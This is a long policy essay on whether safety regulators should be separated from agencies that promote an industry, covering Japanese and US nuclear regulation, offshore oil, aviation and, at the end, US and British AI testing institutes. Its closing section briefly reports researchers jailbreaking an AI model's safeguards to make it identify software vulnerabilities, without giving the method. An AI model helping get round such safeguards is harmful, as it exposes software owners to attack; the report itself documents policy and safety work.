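The IAEA reviewed the NRA in January 2016. Its team found that the new regulator had shown independence and openness, but that it needed more skilled staff and a better inspection system. The praise alone is weak evidence, since an IAEA team had also called NISA effectively independent. Japan's response to the review is stronger evidence. Japan had reportedly not acted on the inspection problems raised in 2007, but parliament amended the reactor law in 2017, after the new review. In 2020 the NRA began a new inspection program that gives inspectors free access to plants and lets them concentrate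 on the greatest risks instead of working through a fixed list.

Florentine Koppenborg, a political scientist, makes the fullest case that the reform changed who had power. In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023), she argues that the NRA resisted capture and imposed safety rules on companies that had previously helped shape such rules. The new rules directly raised the cost of nuclear power, and lawsuits against restarts raised it further. The NRA's wider emergency planning zones also gave more communities a stake in each plant. The government kept its pro-nuclear policy but lost much of its ability to carry it out, as did the power companies.

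The record of restarts supports her. The LDP wanted nuclear power and governed without a break from December 2012, yet only five reactors had restarted by early 2017. Courts and local governments caused some of the delay, so not all of it reflects the NRA's influence. The NRA had approved ten reactors by then, but five were still waiting to restart, and a court had stopped two of the five that had restarted. Power companies are not legally required to get local governments' agreement, but in practice they wait for it.

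Her argument is about the NRA's power over the decisions the law assigned to it, but a government that finds those decisions inconvenient can also change the law.

### The limit on a reactor's life

Under the 2012 reforms, a reactor could run for 40 years, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. In May 2023 parliament moved this limit from the reactor safety law to the electricity business law, which METI administers, and the METI minister now decides on extensions. Companies can also exclude time a reactor spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews and court orders. A reactor that started in 1985 and stood idle for ten years for such reasons could therefore run until 2055, at age 70. After a reactor has run for 30 years, the NRA must still approve a plan for managing its aging, and must do so again at least every ten years.

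In February 2023, the commissioners voted four to one for the NRA's part of the change. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, saying that no new scientific or technical finding justified the change and that it would not make reactors safer. Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favor but complained that a deadline set by others had rushed the discussion.

The majority's position had some basis in the principle of separating promotion from safety regulation. In 2020 the NRA took the view that how long a country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, and that the NRA's job was to judge whether a particular reactor was safe. If that is right, the 2012 law had given a regulator a decision that belonged to the promoters, and the 2023 law corrected this.

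But the age limit also worked as a safety rule, because it gave some protection against aging that inspectors might miss. Parts also age while a reactor is idle. The 2023 law brought back a small part of METI's dual mandate by letting the minister who wants the electricity extend the period in which those risks build up. The NRA now has to find a specific fault to stop a reactor that the old limit would have closed automatically.

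The way the NRA and METI prepared the change caused a separate dispute. According to Shimbun Akahata, officials in the NRA's secretariat had privately coordinated with METI's energy agency before the commissioners discussed the change in public. Two agencies whose laws overlap need to talk, and the contacts do not show that METI dictated the result. But the NRA's practice of opening its meetings did not make the important early discussions public, because they took place between staff. NAIIC had recommended publishing the minutes of this kind of meeting.

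### Staff on loan from the industry

The return rule covers government officials, and the NRA also takes staff on loan from private companies. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power, examined government data on these secondments in January 2026. Its *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reports that their number has risen significantly since 2012. Some of the seconded staff came from companies that the NRA regulates, or from those companies' subcontractors, and worked in the NRA's licensing departments and regional offices.

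CNIC acknowledged that seconded staff make up a fairly small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees. Government rules forbid them to work on matters involving their own company or to hold a post that could approve its licenses. These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone on loan from a power company can still work on a standard that all power companies must meet, and will return to the industry afterward.

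The 2012 law partly encouraged this by directing the government to recruit specialists from private businesses, as well as from universities and abroad. NISA had also depended on industry experts. Permanent hires from industry would bring the same knowledge and have no employer to go back to, but they would probably cost more and be harder to find.

### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, is in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Its owner, the Chubu Electric Power Company, shut it down at the government's request in 2011 and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. The most important number in the application was the strongest shaking the plant would have to withstand. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal (about 1.2 times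 the acceleration of gravity), according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

Chubu had manipulated the calculations behind it. The company told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as its "representative wave." But its employees first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

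This is hard to detect. Suppose, for example, that a representative set of simulations would average 100 units of shaking, but the company prefers a wave of 80. It can run simulations until it has 19 others that average about 80, then submit only those 20. A reviewer who checks them will find that each is calculated correctly and that the chosen wave is the closest to the average. The reviewer can detect the selection only by seeing every simulation the company ran or by running a new set independently.

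Chubu appointed a committee of outside lawyers, which examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct such as false explanations and concealment in at least 208. The committee could not reach a conclusion on the other 17 because too few records survived. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed employees' warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

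The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower. It investigated for several months and suspended its review in December 2025 (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026). In July 2026 it announced that Chubu had tried to hide data even after the investigation began. Chubu withdrew its applications in September, and its president and chairman resigned. Zhang's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (December 1, 2026) cited Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of its four categories and that a penalty was expected by the end of the year.

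The NRA's review of Hamaoka was much more thorough than anything NISA did about the tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi. Yet the NRA also ended up relying on a number that the company, Chubu, had produced, even though it had its own earthquake researchers. At Tsuruga, NRA staff caught the rewritten descriptions by comparing documents, but at Hamaoka the evidence was in simulations that Chubu had never submitted, and separation from METI gave the NRA no better access to them.

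The NRA's response to the Hamaoka tip is a better argument for the reform. In 2000 an engineer reported that TEPCO's inspection records were false. The industry ministry's regulators passed his name to the company, and the case became public only two years later. The NRA took the Hamaoka tip seriously and stopped the review while the government was pressing for restarts. The two reactors stayed shut throughout because they could not run without the NRA's approval.

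The committee traced the motive to pressure from top managers, who had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the application team because the review was taking so long. The managers are partly to blame for this pressure, but a demanding regulator gives companies a stronger reason to cheat, so it needs stronger ways to catch them.

METI also has a role in the aftermath. In November Chubu gave the industry minister its plan for reforming the company, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The company still intends to apply again.

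### The complaint that the NRA is too slow

Before the accident, nuclear power supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. Power companies replaced much of it with imported fossil fuel, which raised bills and carbon emissions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices led people to use less heating, and that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. Critics of the NRA argue that it ignores such harms. Freeing a regulator from a minister who promotes nuclear power can make it more willing to insist on a shutdown, but it has little reason to hurry a restart if it gets no blame for idle reactors.

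The NRA's supporters can reply that parliament gave it the job of protecting people from nuclear accidents and left energy supply to METI. If the NRA also had to weigh electricity prices, Japan's nuclear regulator would again have a dual mandate. The NRA also did not cause the shutdown, because nuclear generation had stopped completely by May 2012, before the agency existed. The economists' estimate covers only the first few years after the accident. Later delays had several causes. The NRA approved the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor in 2017, but TEPCO did not restart it until January 2026, after the security order and a long wait for local consent.

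The reply is weaker for the reviews themselves. At Hamaoka, the NRA accepted a false number after nine years of meetings, so the length of a review is poor evidence of its quality. An independent check of Chubu's simulations might have been faster and safer.

The NRA has proposed changing the order of its reviews so that it assesses a site's earthquake and tsunami hazards before the plant's design. Shimbun Akahata's *原発規制緩和撤回を/岩渕氏、規制委を批判/参院調査会* (2026) reports that the Atomic Energy Association, an industry body, and the power companies had asked for this change to reduce rework on new reactors. Iwabuchi accused the NRA of following the wishes of the companies it regulates. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, answered that the required level of safety would not change.

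The proposal for an early hazard review is sensible for cases like Tsuruga, where a fault under the reactor made the rest of the design irrelevant. It would not by itself lower any standard. But the hazard figures would shape every later decision about the design, and these are the kind of figures Chubu falsified for Hamaoka. An early review would need a stronger check on the company's data than Hamaoka received.

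Meanwhile, political pressure for more nuclear power has grown. In July 2026 the government announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors for the 2040s. On August 26, a council chaired by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi adopted an energy package that calls for the maximum use of nuclear power, with safety as a "fundamental prerequisite," according to Ohno (2026), in *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package*.

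On June 8 the LDP had asked Takaichi to relax the return rule, which the party had helped extend to all staff in 2012. It cited an IAEA recommendation that Japan make it easier for the NRA's staff to move between jobs. The government has reportedly begun considering a legal change to let all staff except senior officials move to departments that promote nuclear power. This could make the NRA easier to staff, since few young officials want to close off part of their careers. It would also bring back the problem of inspectors who expect to work for the promoters later.

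The same LDP proposal also challenges the NRA more directly. According to Shimbun Akahata, which opposes nuclear power and quotes only part of the sentence, the party wrote that enforcing safety rules must not stop reactors from operating. Taken literally, that would remove the power the NRA used at Sendai. When Iwabuchi questioned him on June 17 about the change to the return rule, Yamanaka acknowledged that the IAEA had recommended it, but said it would raise concerns about the NRA's independence and needed careful consideration.

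## Evidence from other agencies on whether separation works

The American offshore reform and the Japanese nuclear reform each involved a single regulator, so neither can show whether a dual mandate generally makes safety regulation worse. Carrigan looked for a general pattern in data on 144 US federal agencies. Older reforms of nuclear, offshore and aviation safety provide more evidence, and their effects have had decades to appear.

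### Scores for 144 agencies

Carrigan used performance scores from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. From 2002 to 2008, under President George W. Bush, its examiners worked with agency staff to rate nearly every federal program on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results section, which made up half of a program's grade and measured how far the program had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programs to the agencies that ran them and gave each agency an average score out of 100, weighted toward programs with more funding. He classed an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory program and at least one of another kind, such as research, grants or loans.

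| Programs the agency ran | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that were not mixed averaged 56.9, nine points higher than the mixed ones. If mixing made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time (p = 0.017). The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department, so a few badly run departments cannot explain it.

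The political adjustment matters because Bush's own staff oversaw the scoring. Carrigan measured agencies' leanings with a survey in which academics, journalists and think-tank staff rated them from liberal to conservative. Conservative agencies scored higher. A difference in leaning about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments went with a score 11 points higher, which is more than the gap between mixed agencies and the rest. This is a good reason to distrust the scores as a ranking of individual agencies. But political leaning doesn't explain the gap, which was no smaller after the adjustment.

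The two groups' scores also overlap a great deal. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mixed agency would outscore a randomly chosen agency from the other group about 37 percent of the time.

### Mixed agencies did no worse at regulation

Carrigan found that mixed agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programs as on their other programs, averaging 49.0 and 48.2. Their overall scores also showed no clear relationship to the share of their budget that went to regulation. People who blamed dual mandates for Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima thought promotion had crowded out safety. If that happened generally, mixed agencies should have scored worse on regulation than on their other work. Instead, they seem to have done everything somewhat worse than other agencies.

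This counts against the idea that mixed agencies usually sacrifice regulation, but it is weak evidence about disasters. The scores measured goals met, not accidents prevented, and a regulator can meet its inspection target while the risk of an accident grows. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book raises the opposite problem, that a heavy-handed regulator might score well while destroying an industry. The non-regulatory programs also varied widely, so the 38 agencies cannot all be treated as examples of a dual mandate. An agency that limited water pollution and paid for sewage treatment, for example, would count as mixed, though the two jobs hardly conflict.

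For anyone thinking of splitting an agency, the most useful comparison is between regulatory work in mixed agencies, which scored 49.0, and in agencies that only regulate, which scored 63.3. The size of this 14-point gap is uncertain because only 11 agencies were purely regulatory. A rough calculation from Carrigan's figures gives a 95 percent range from about zero to nearly 30 points.

Carrigan also tested other combinations of work and concluded that most did not have the same problem, but the evidence for that conclusion is thin. Agencies that combined loan programs with other work scored about 8 points lower, and those that did so with block grants scored 7 points lower. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero, but both are close to the 9.5-point gap for regulators, so regulators may not be a special case.

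Even a well-established gap would not show that splitting an agency improves it. Carrigan points out that legislators sometimes combine functions because the work is hard to divide, and that difficulty may remain after a split. The data could also understate the harm of mixing functions if governments had already broken up the worst mixed agencies.

### How much goal ambiguity explains

Carrigan used government surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008, with more than 400,000 completed responses, to test whether goal ambiguity, or staff uncertainty about priorities, explained the lower scores. In mixed agencies, 29.1 percent of staff strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities," compared with 32.3 percent elsewhere. Agencies whose goals were clearer to staff also tended to perform better, scoring about 4 points higher when the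 share who strongly agreed was 7 percentage points higher.

Ambiguity seems to explain little of the gap. When Carrigan compared agencies whose staff were equally clear about their goals, the gap fell only from 9.5 points to 8.2, or about 14 percent. When he compared agencies within the same department, clarity had no detectable effect and the gap stayed at 9.5. One survey statement is a crude measure of clarity, so ambiguity may matter more than this, but Carrigan got similar results with a broader set of statements. Telling staff more clearly that safety comes first would probably fix only a small part of the problem.

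He suspects that much of the rest comes from coordination. An agency can reduce conflict between its goals by keeping the staff who pursue them apart, but those staff then find it harder to work together on overlapping tasks. This explanation is plausible and fits what he found at MMS, but he had no measure of coordination for the 144 agencies, so he couldn't test it statistically.

### A model of when to combine

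Carrigan also built a mathematical model of a politician who has two goals, one regulatory and one not, and must give them to one agency or two. With two agencies, she sets each budget before she knows how conditions will change. A single agency can see the changes and move resources to where they are needed, but it is unsure how much she values each goal, so it may move them to the wrong place.

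In the model, the case for combining gets stronger as the politician cares more about succeeding at both goals together, and weaker as the agency becomes less sure of her priorities. The best choice also depends on how outside changes affect the two goals:

- If changes help or hurt both goals alike, there is little to gain from moving resources, but a misunderstanding about priorities does little harm.
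- If changes affect the goals in unrelated ways, flexibility is most valuable, but ambiguity can also do the most damage.
- If changes that help one goal tend to hurt the other, separation is typically better.

Carrigan describes how growing interest in deepwater drilling in the 1990s brought record lease sales but forced the safety program to rethink its approach. In his model, separating leasing from safety would often be the better choice in those conditions, unless politicians badly wanted success at both.

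The model leaves out two important problems, agency capture and disagreement between Congress and the president, because its agency faithfully tries to do what a single politician wants. Its measure of a good structure is also how well the structure satisfies that politician, not how safe it keeps the public. A politician who gives little thought to rare disasters could be content with an agency that neglects them. In a review of Carrigan (2017), the book that grew out of this work, David Carter credited Carrigan with "a hypothesis ready for empirical inquiry." That description fits the model, which needs testing against real mergers and splits before anyone uses it to design a regulator.

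### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 made it responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location inadequate, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The AEC already had some separation between units. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran its development programs, and had them report directly to the commissioners. But its reactor development division still controlled reactor safety research. The division's director, Milton Shaw, put the breeder reactor, a future design, ahead of safety research on the reactors that power companies were already buying. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts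 said they doubted the AEC's assumptions about emergency cooling.

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation should go to different agencies. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners with fixed terms. A new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

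The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. Four years after it opened, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. It concluded that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

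No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. The 1974 law that separated regulation from promotion may deserve some of the credit, but after the accident the NRC also tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Fear of another accident probably did more to bring about these changes than the law did.

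The NRC could also be lenient without any duty to promote nuclear power. In 2001 its staff prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, a company's costs can influence a regulator even when nobody above it has a growth target.

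### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. The White House order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, states that between 1954 and 1978 the country authorized 133 reactors that were later completed, and only a fraction as many afterward. The AEC existed for most of the first period, so the comparison suggests that the separate regulator became an obstacle, though the NRC alone can't explain the decline. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than power companies had expected, construction costs rose, and the companies stopped ordering reactors.

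The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim of the reform as "balancing safety concerns" with the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. The NRC would also have to decide applications to build and operate reactors within 18 months. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The NRC could still reject applications under the deadline, but asking it to weigh economic benefits against safety brings back part of the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974.

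The president also gained more control over the commissioners. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had previously chaired the NRC. Hanson said the firing was without cause and contrary to law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction."

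A year later, the Supreme Court made such firings much easier to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, it ruled that a president can remove the heads of multimember agencies without cause. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School noted that the ruling did not explicitly end the protections at the federal energy commission, so later cases may test how far it reaches. But if it covers the NRC, the agency's leaders no longer have the protection from removal that an independent regulator needs.

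Several of the new rules affect who checks the NRC's work and whose evidence it uses. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets its reviewers draw on the Energy Department's or War Department's earlier approval of a demonstration reactor when a company wants to build a commercial version. The NRC says it will still evaluate safety independently, and applicants must identify any differences between the two reactors that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Using existing test results makes sense. But the Energy Department promotes nuclear power and wants its demonstration reactors to lead to commercial ones, so the NRC's reviewers will need to question its conclusions as closely as they would a company's.

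In November the NRC also announced a rule to narrow the reviews by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an outside expert panel that Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. The committee would concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change. In July, Democrats had objected to a bill that would also limit independent reviews of reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). Narrower reviews would give the experts more time for unfamiliar designs, but would be less likely to catch a mistake in a design thought to be well understood.

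The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, denies that his agency has given up its autonomy. He said in June 2026 that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is growing quickly (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on two congressional spending subcommittees, wrote to him about the scale of the NRC's rewrite of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of so many changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They were particularly worried by a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds.

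It is too early to know whether any of this will make reactors less safe. The president did it while the NRC remained separate from the Energy Department, so the separation Congress created in 1974 offered little protection from a president who wanted more reactors.

### British offshore safety after Piper Alpha

In the 1980s Britain's Department of Energy licensed North Sea oil fields, encouraged companies to develop them and inspected the platforms for safety. A government committee chaired by J. H. Burgoyne considered this arrangement in 1980. Most of its members wanted the department to keep responsibility for safety, though two trade unionists dissented.

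On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The fire burst the pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He criticized Occidental, which ran the platform, for failing to make its work permit system function properly and for preparing badly for a major emergency.

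Cullen also found that the department's inspections were too superficial to test how Occidental managed safety. One inspector visited the platform a month before the disaster and missed failings that Cullen thought were easy to find. The department had too few inspectors, and it trained and led them poorly.

He recommended moving offshore safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, which answered to a different minister. He also proposed that every operator submit a "safety case," a document showing that it had identified the major hazards on its platform and brought them under control. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The HSE took over in April 1991, and the safety case rules followed in 1992.

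Britain has not had another offshore disaster on that scale. But the HSE received new rules and more inspectors at about the same time as its new responsibilities, so the improvement can't be credited to separation alone. Cullen preferred the HSE largely because its approach already resembled the one he wanted for the North Sea. The British record can't show whether the energy department, given enough inspectors, would have applied the safety case rules properly. Moving the work was necessary for the rules to succeed if the department would have applied them halfheartedly, but it mattered much less if the department would have applied them well.

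Norway's experience makes it a little easier to separate the effects of rules from those of agency structure. During the 1980s, Norway began making oil companies responsible for managing their own risks, under a single directorate that handled both petroleum resources and safety. The country did not create a separate safety agency until 2004. A combined body could therefore introduce this kind of regulation. But as an unusual safeguard, the directorate reported to the oil ministry on resources and to a different ministry on safety, so the minister with an interest in more oil production did not supervise safety.

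The HSE's own inspections showed the limits of the British reform. Between 2004 and 2007, the agency examined nearly 100 offshore installations and found equipment in poor condition on many of them. By then it had been separate from the energy department for more than a decade and had accepted a safety case for every installation.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

A legislature can remove promotion from an agency's duties instead of splitting the agency. The US Congress did this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which it had created in 1958 to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety.

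In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Some FAA staff had recommended in February that the agency reexamine the airline's fitness to fly, but their superiors had not acted. The FAA had also declined, partly because of the cost, to require smoke detectors and fire-suppression systems in the type of cargo hold where the fire started. That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety its highest priority, but left the organization intact. The lawmakers who negotiated the final bill explained that they meant only to address any public perception of a conflict, not to require changes in the FAA's structure or functions. The FAA also still had a legal duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

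Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and raised the question of how much had changed. In both, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. A House committee concluded in September 2020 that mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and grossly insufficient FAA oversight contributed to the crashes.

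The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the checking of the company's designs for it. About 45 people in an FAA office oversaw some 1,500 of these employees. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA did not understand the new software well enough to judge it independently. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

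Some inquiries faulted the system of delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary largely defended it in January 2020. One practical reason to delegate is that the FAA would otherwise need far more engineers. In December 2020, Congress tightened the system by giving the FAA more say over which Boeing employees could act for it.

The inquiries are good evidence that changing a statute's wording does not make a regulator independent of the company it oversees, but much weaker evidence that splitting the FAA would have prevented the crashes. A separate safety agency would still have needed Boeing's engineers to explain the software, and might have relied on them just as heavily. The criticism is also complicated by the FAA's wider record, since US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years under its oversight without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January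 2025. Better aircraft, training and reporting of near misses all contributed, so that record doesn't prove the 1996 reform worked.

The FAA has since returned some safety checks to Boeing. It took over the final checks on new 737 MAX planes in 2019 and on 787s in 2022, and in July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again do all of them (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). For most of the previous year the company and the agency had alternated weeks, and the FAA said their findings were similar. These checks cover individual planes before delivery, not the approval of a new design, which was the stage at which the flawed 737 MAX software was approved. The FAA says the change will let its inspectors spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well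 the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

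## AI testing institutes inside the US and British departments that promote AI

The United States and Britain each have a small government body that tests the most capable AI models, housed in a department that works to expand the AI industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

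Neither institute can set binding rules or stop a company from releasing a model, so they are not safety regulators like NISA or BSEE. They issue no permits, so pressure to promote AI can't make them approve one too quickly. If that pressure interferes with their work, it will probably affect what they test, what they publish and whether anyone in power listens to them.

### The Commerce Department's roles

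The Commerce Department promotes AI, restricts its export and tests it. In July 2025 President Trump told the department to set up a program to export American AI in packages of chips, models and applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a license on national security grounds, but the department has presented some of those decisions as promotion too. When it let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, it said the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance."

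CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST, BIS and the export promoters are already separate agencies with their own heads, but all answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who can trade one goal against another, as the interior secretary could with BOEM and BSEE.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

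The Biden administration created CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023. The institute couldn't demand access to a model, but since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, have let it test their models before release.

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced the change to CAISI, which removed the word "safety" from the center's name. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science." CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and took on the task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Opposing foreign regulation is a form of promotion, so the testing body itself now has a modest dual mandate.

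MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. The center's later agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release partly support this view. But the Commerce Department renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A secretary who promotes AI exports could therefore shape the terms for testing the exporters' models.

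CAISI also has a tiny budget. It had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. BIS was asking for $301 million for enforcement alone. In the fall of 2026, CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

### The American actions of 2026

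In 2026 the government acted on the most capable models in several ways, and different bodies were in charge each time.

| Action | Who runs it | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | CAISI, with each company's consent | None |
| Choice of models covered by the June order | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | None |
| Early-access framework under the June order | Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments | None, according to the order |
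| Export controls of June 12 | Commerce secretary, with BIS | Yes in practice, but the legal authority is disputed |
| September accord | White House | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

#### The June executive order

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

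The order gives Commerce a minor role. The director of the NSA, which is part of the War Department, decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover. The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments design the framework and consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May would have allowed 90 days of access, and the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultations only after that draft. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order doesn't mention CAISI.

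The government therefore gave its most sensitive testing mainly to security agencies rather than to the department that promotes AI exports. This partly separates testing from promotion, though the order does not give that as a reason. The Treasury also has an interest in economic growth, and the order's opening rules out stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation." The order covers only hacking ability, so CAISI still handles other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, through voluntary tests.

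The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model. Just Security argued that the administration could not have lawfully created one anyway, because the order invoked no statute authorizing it.

#### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. Three days later, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

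Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also develops its own AI. The researchers had found a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities.

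Anthropic disputed how serious this was, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic had a financial interest in showing that the problem was less serious, but the government never published evidence that would let outsiders check the company's claim.

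On June 26 Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks," according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Public access returned on July 1.

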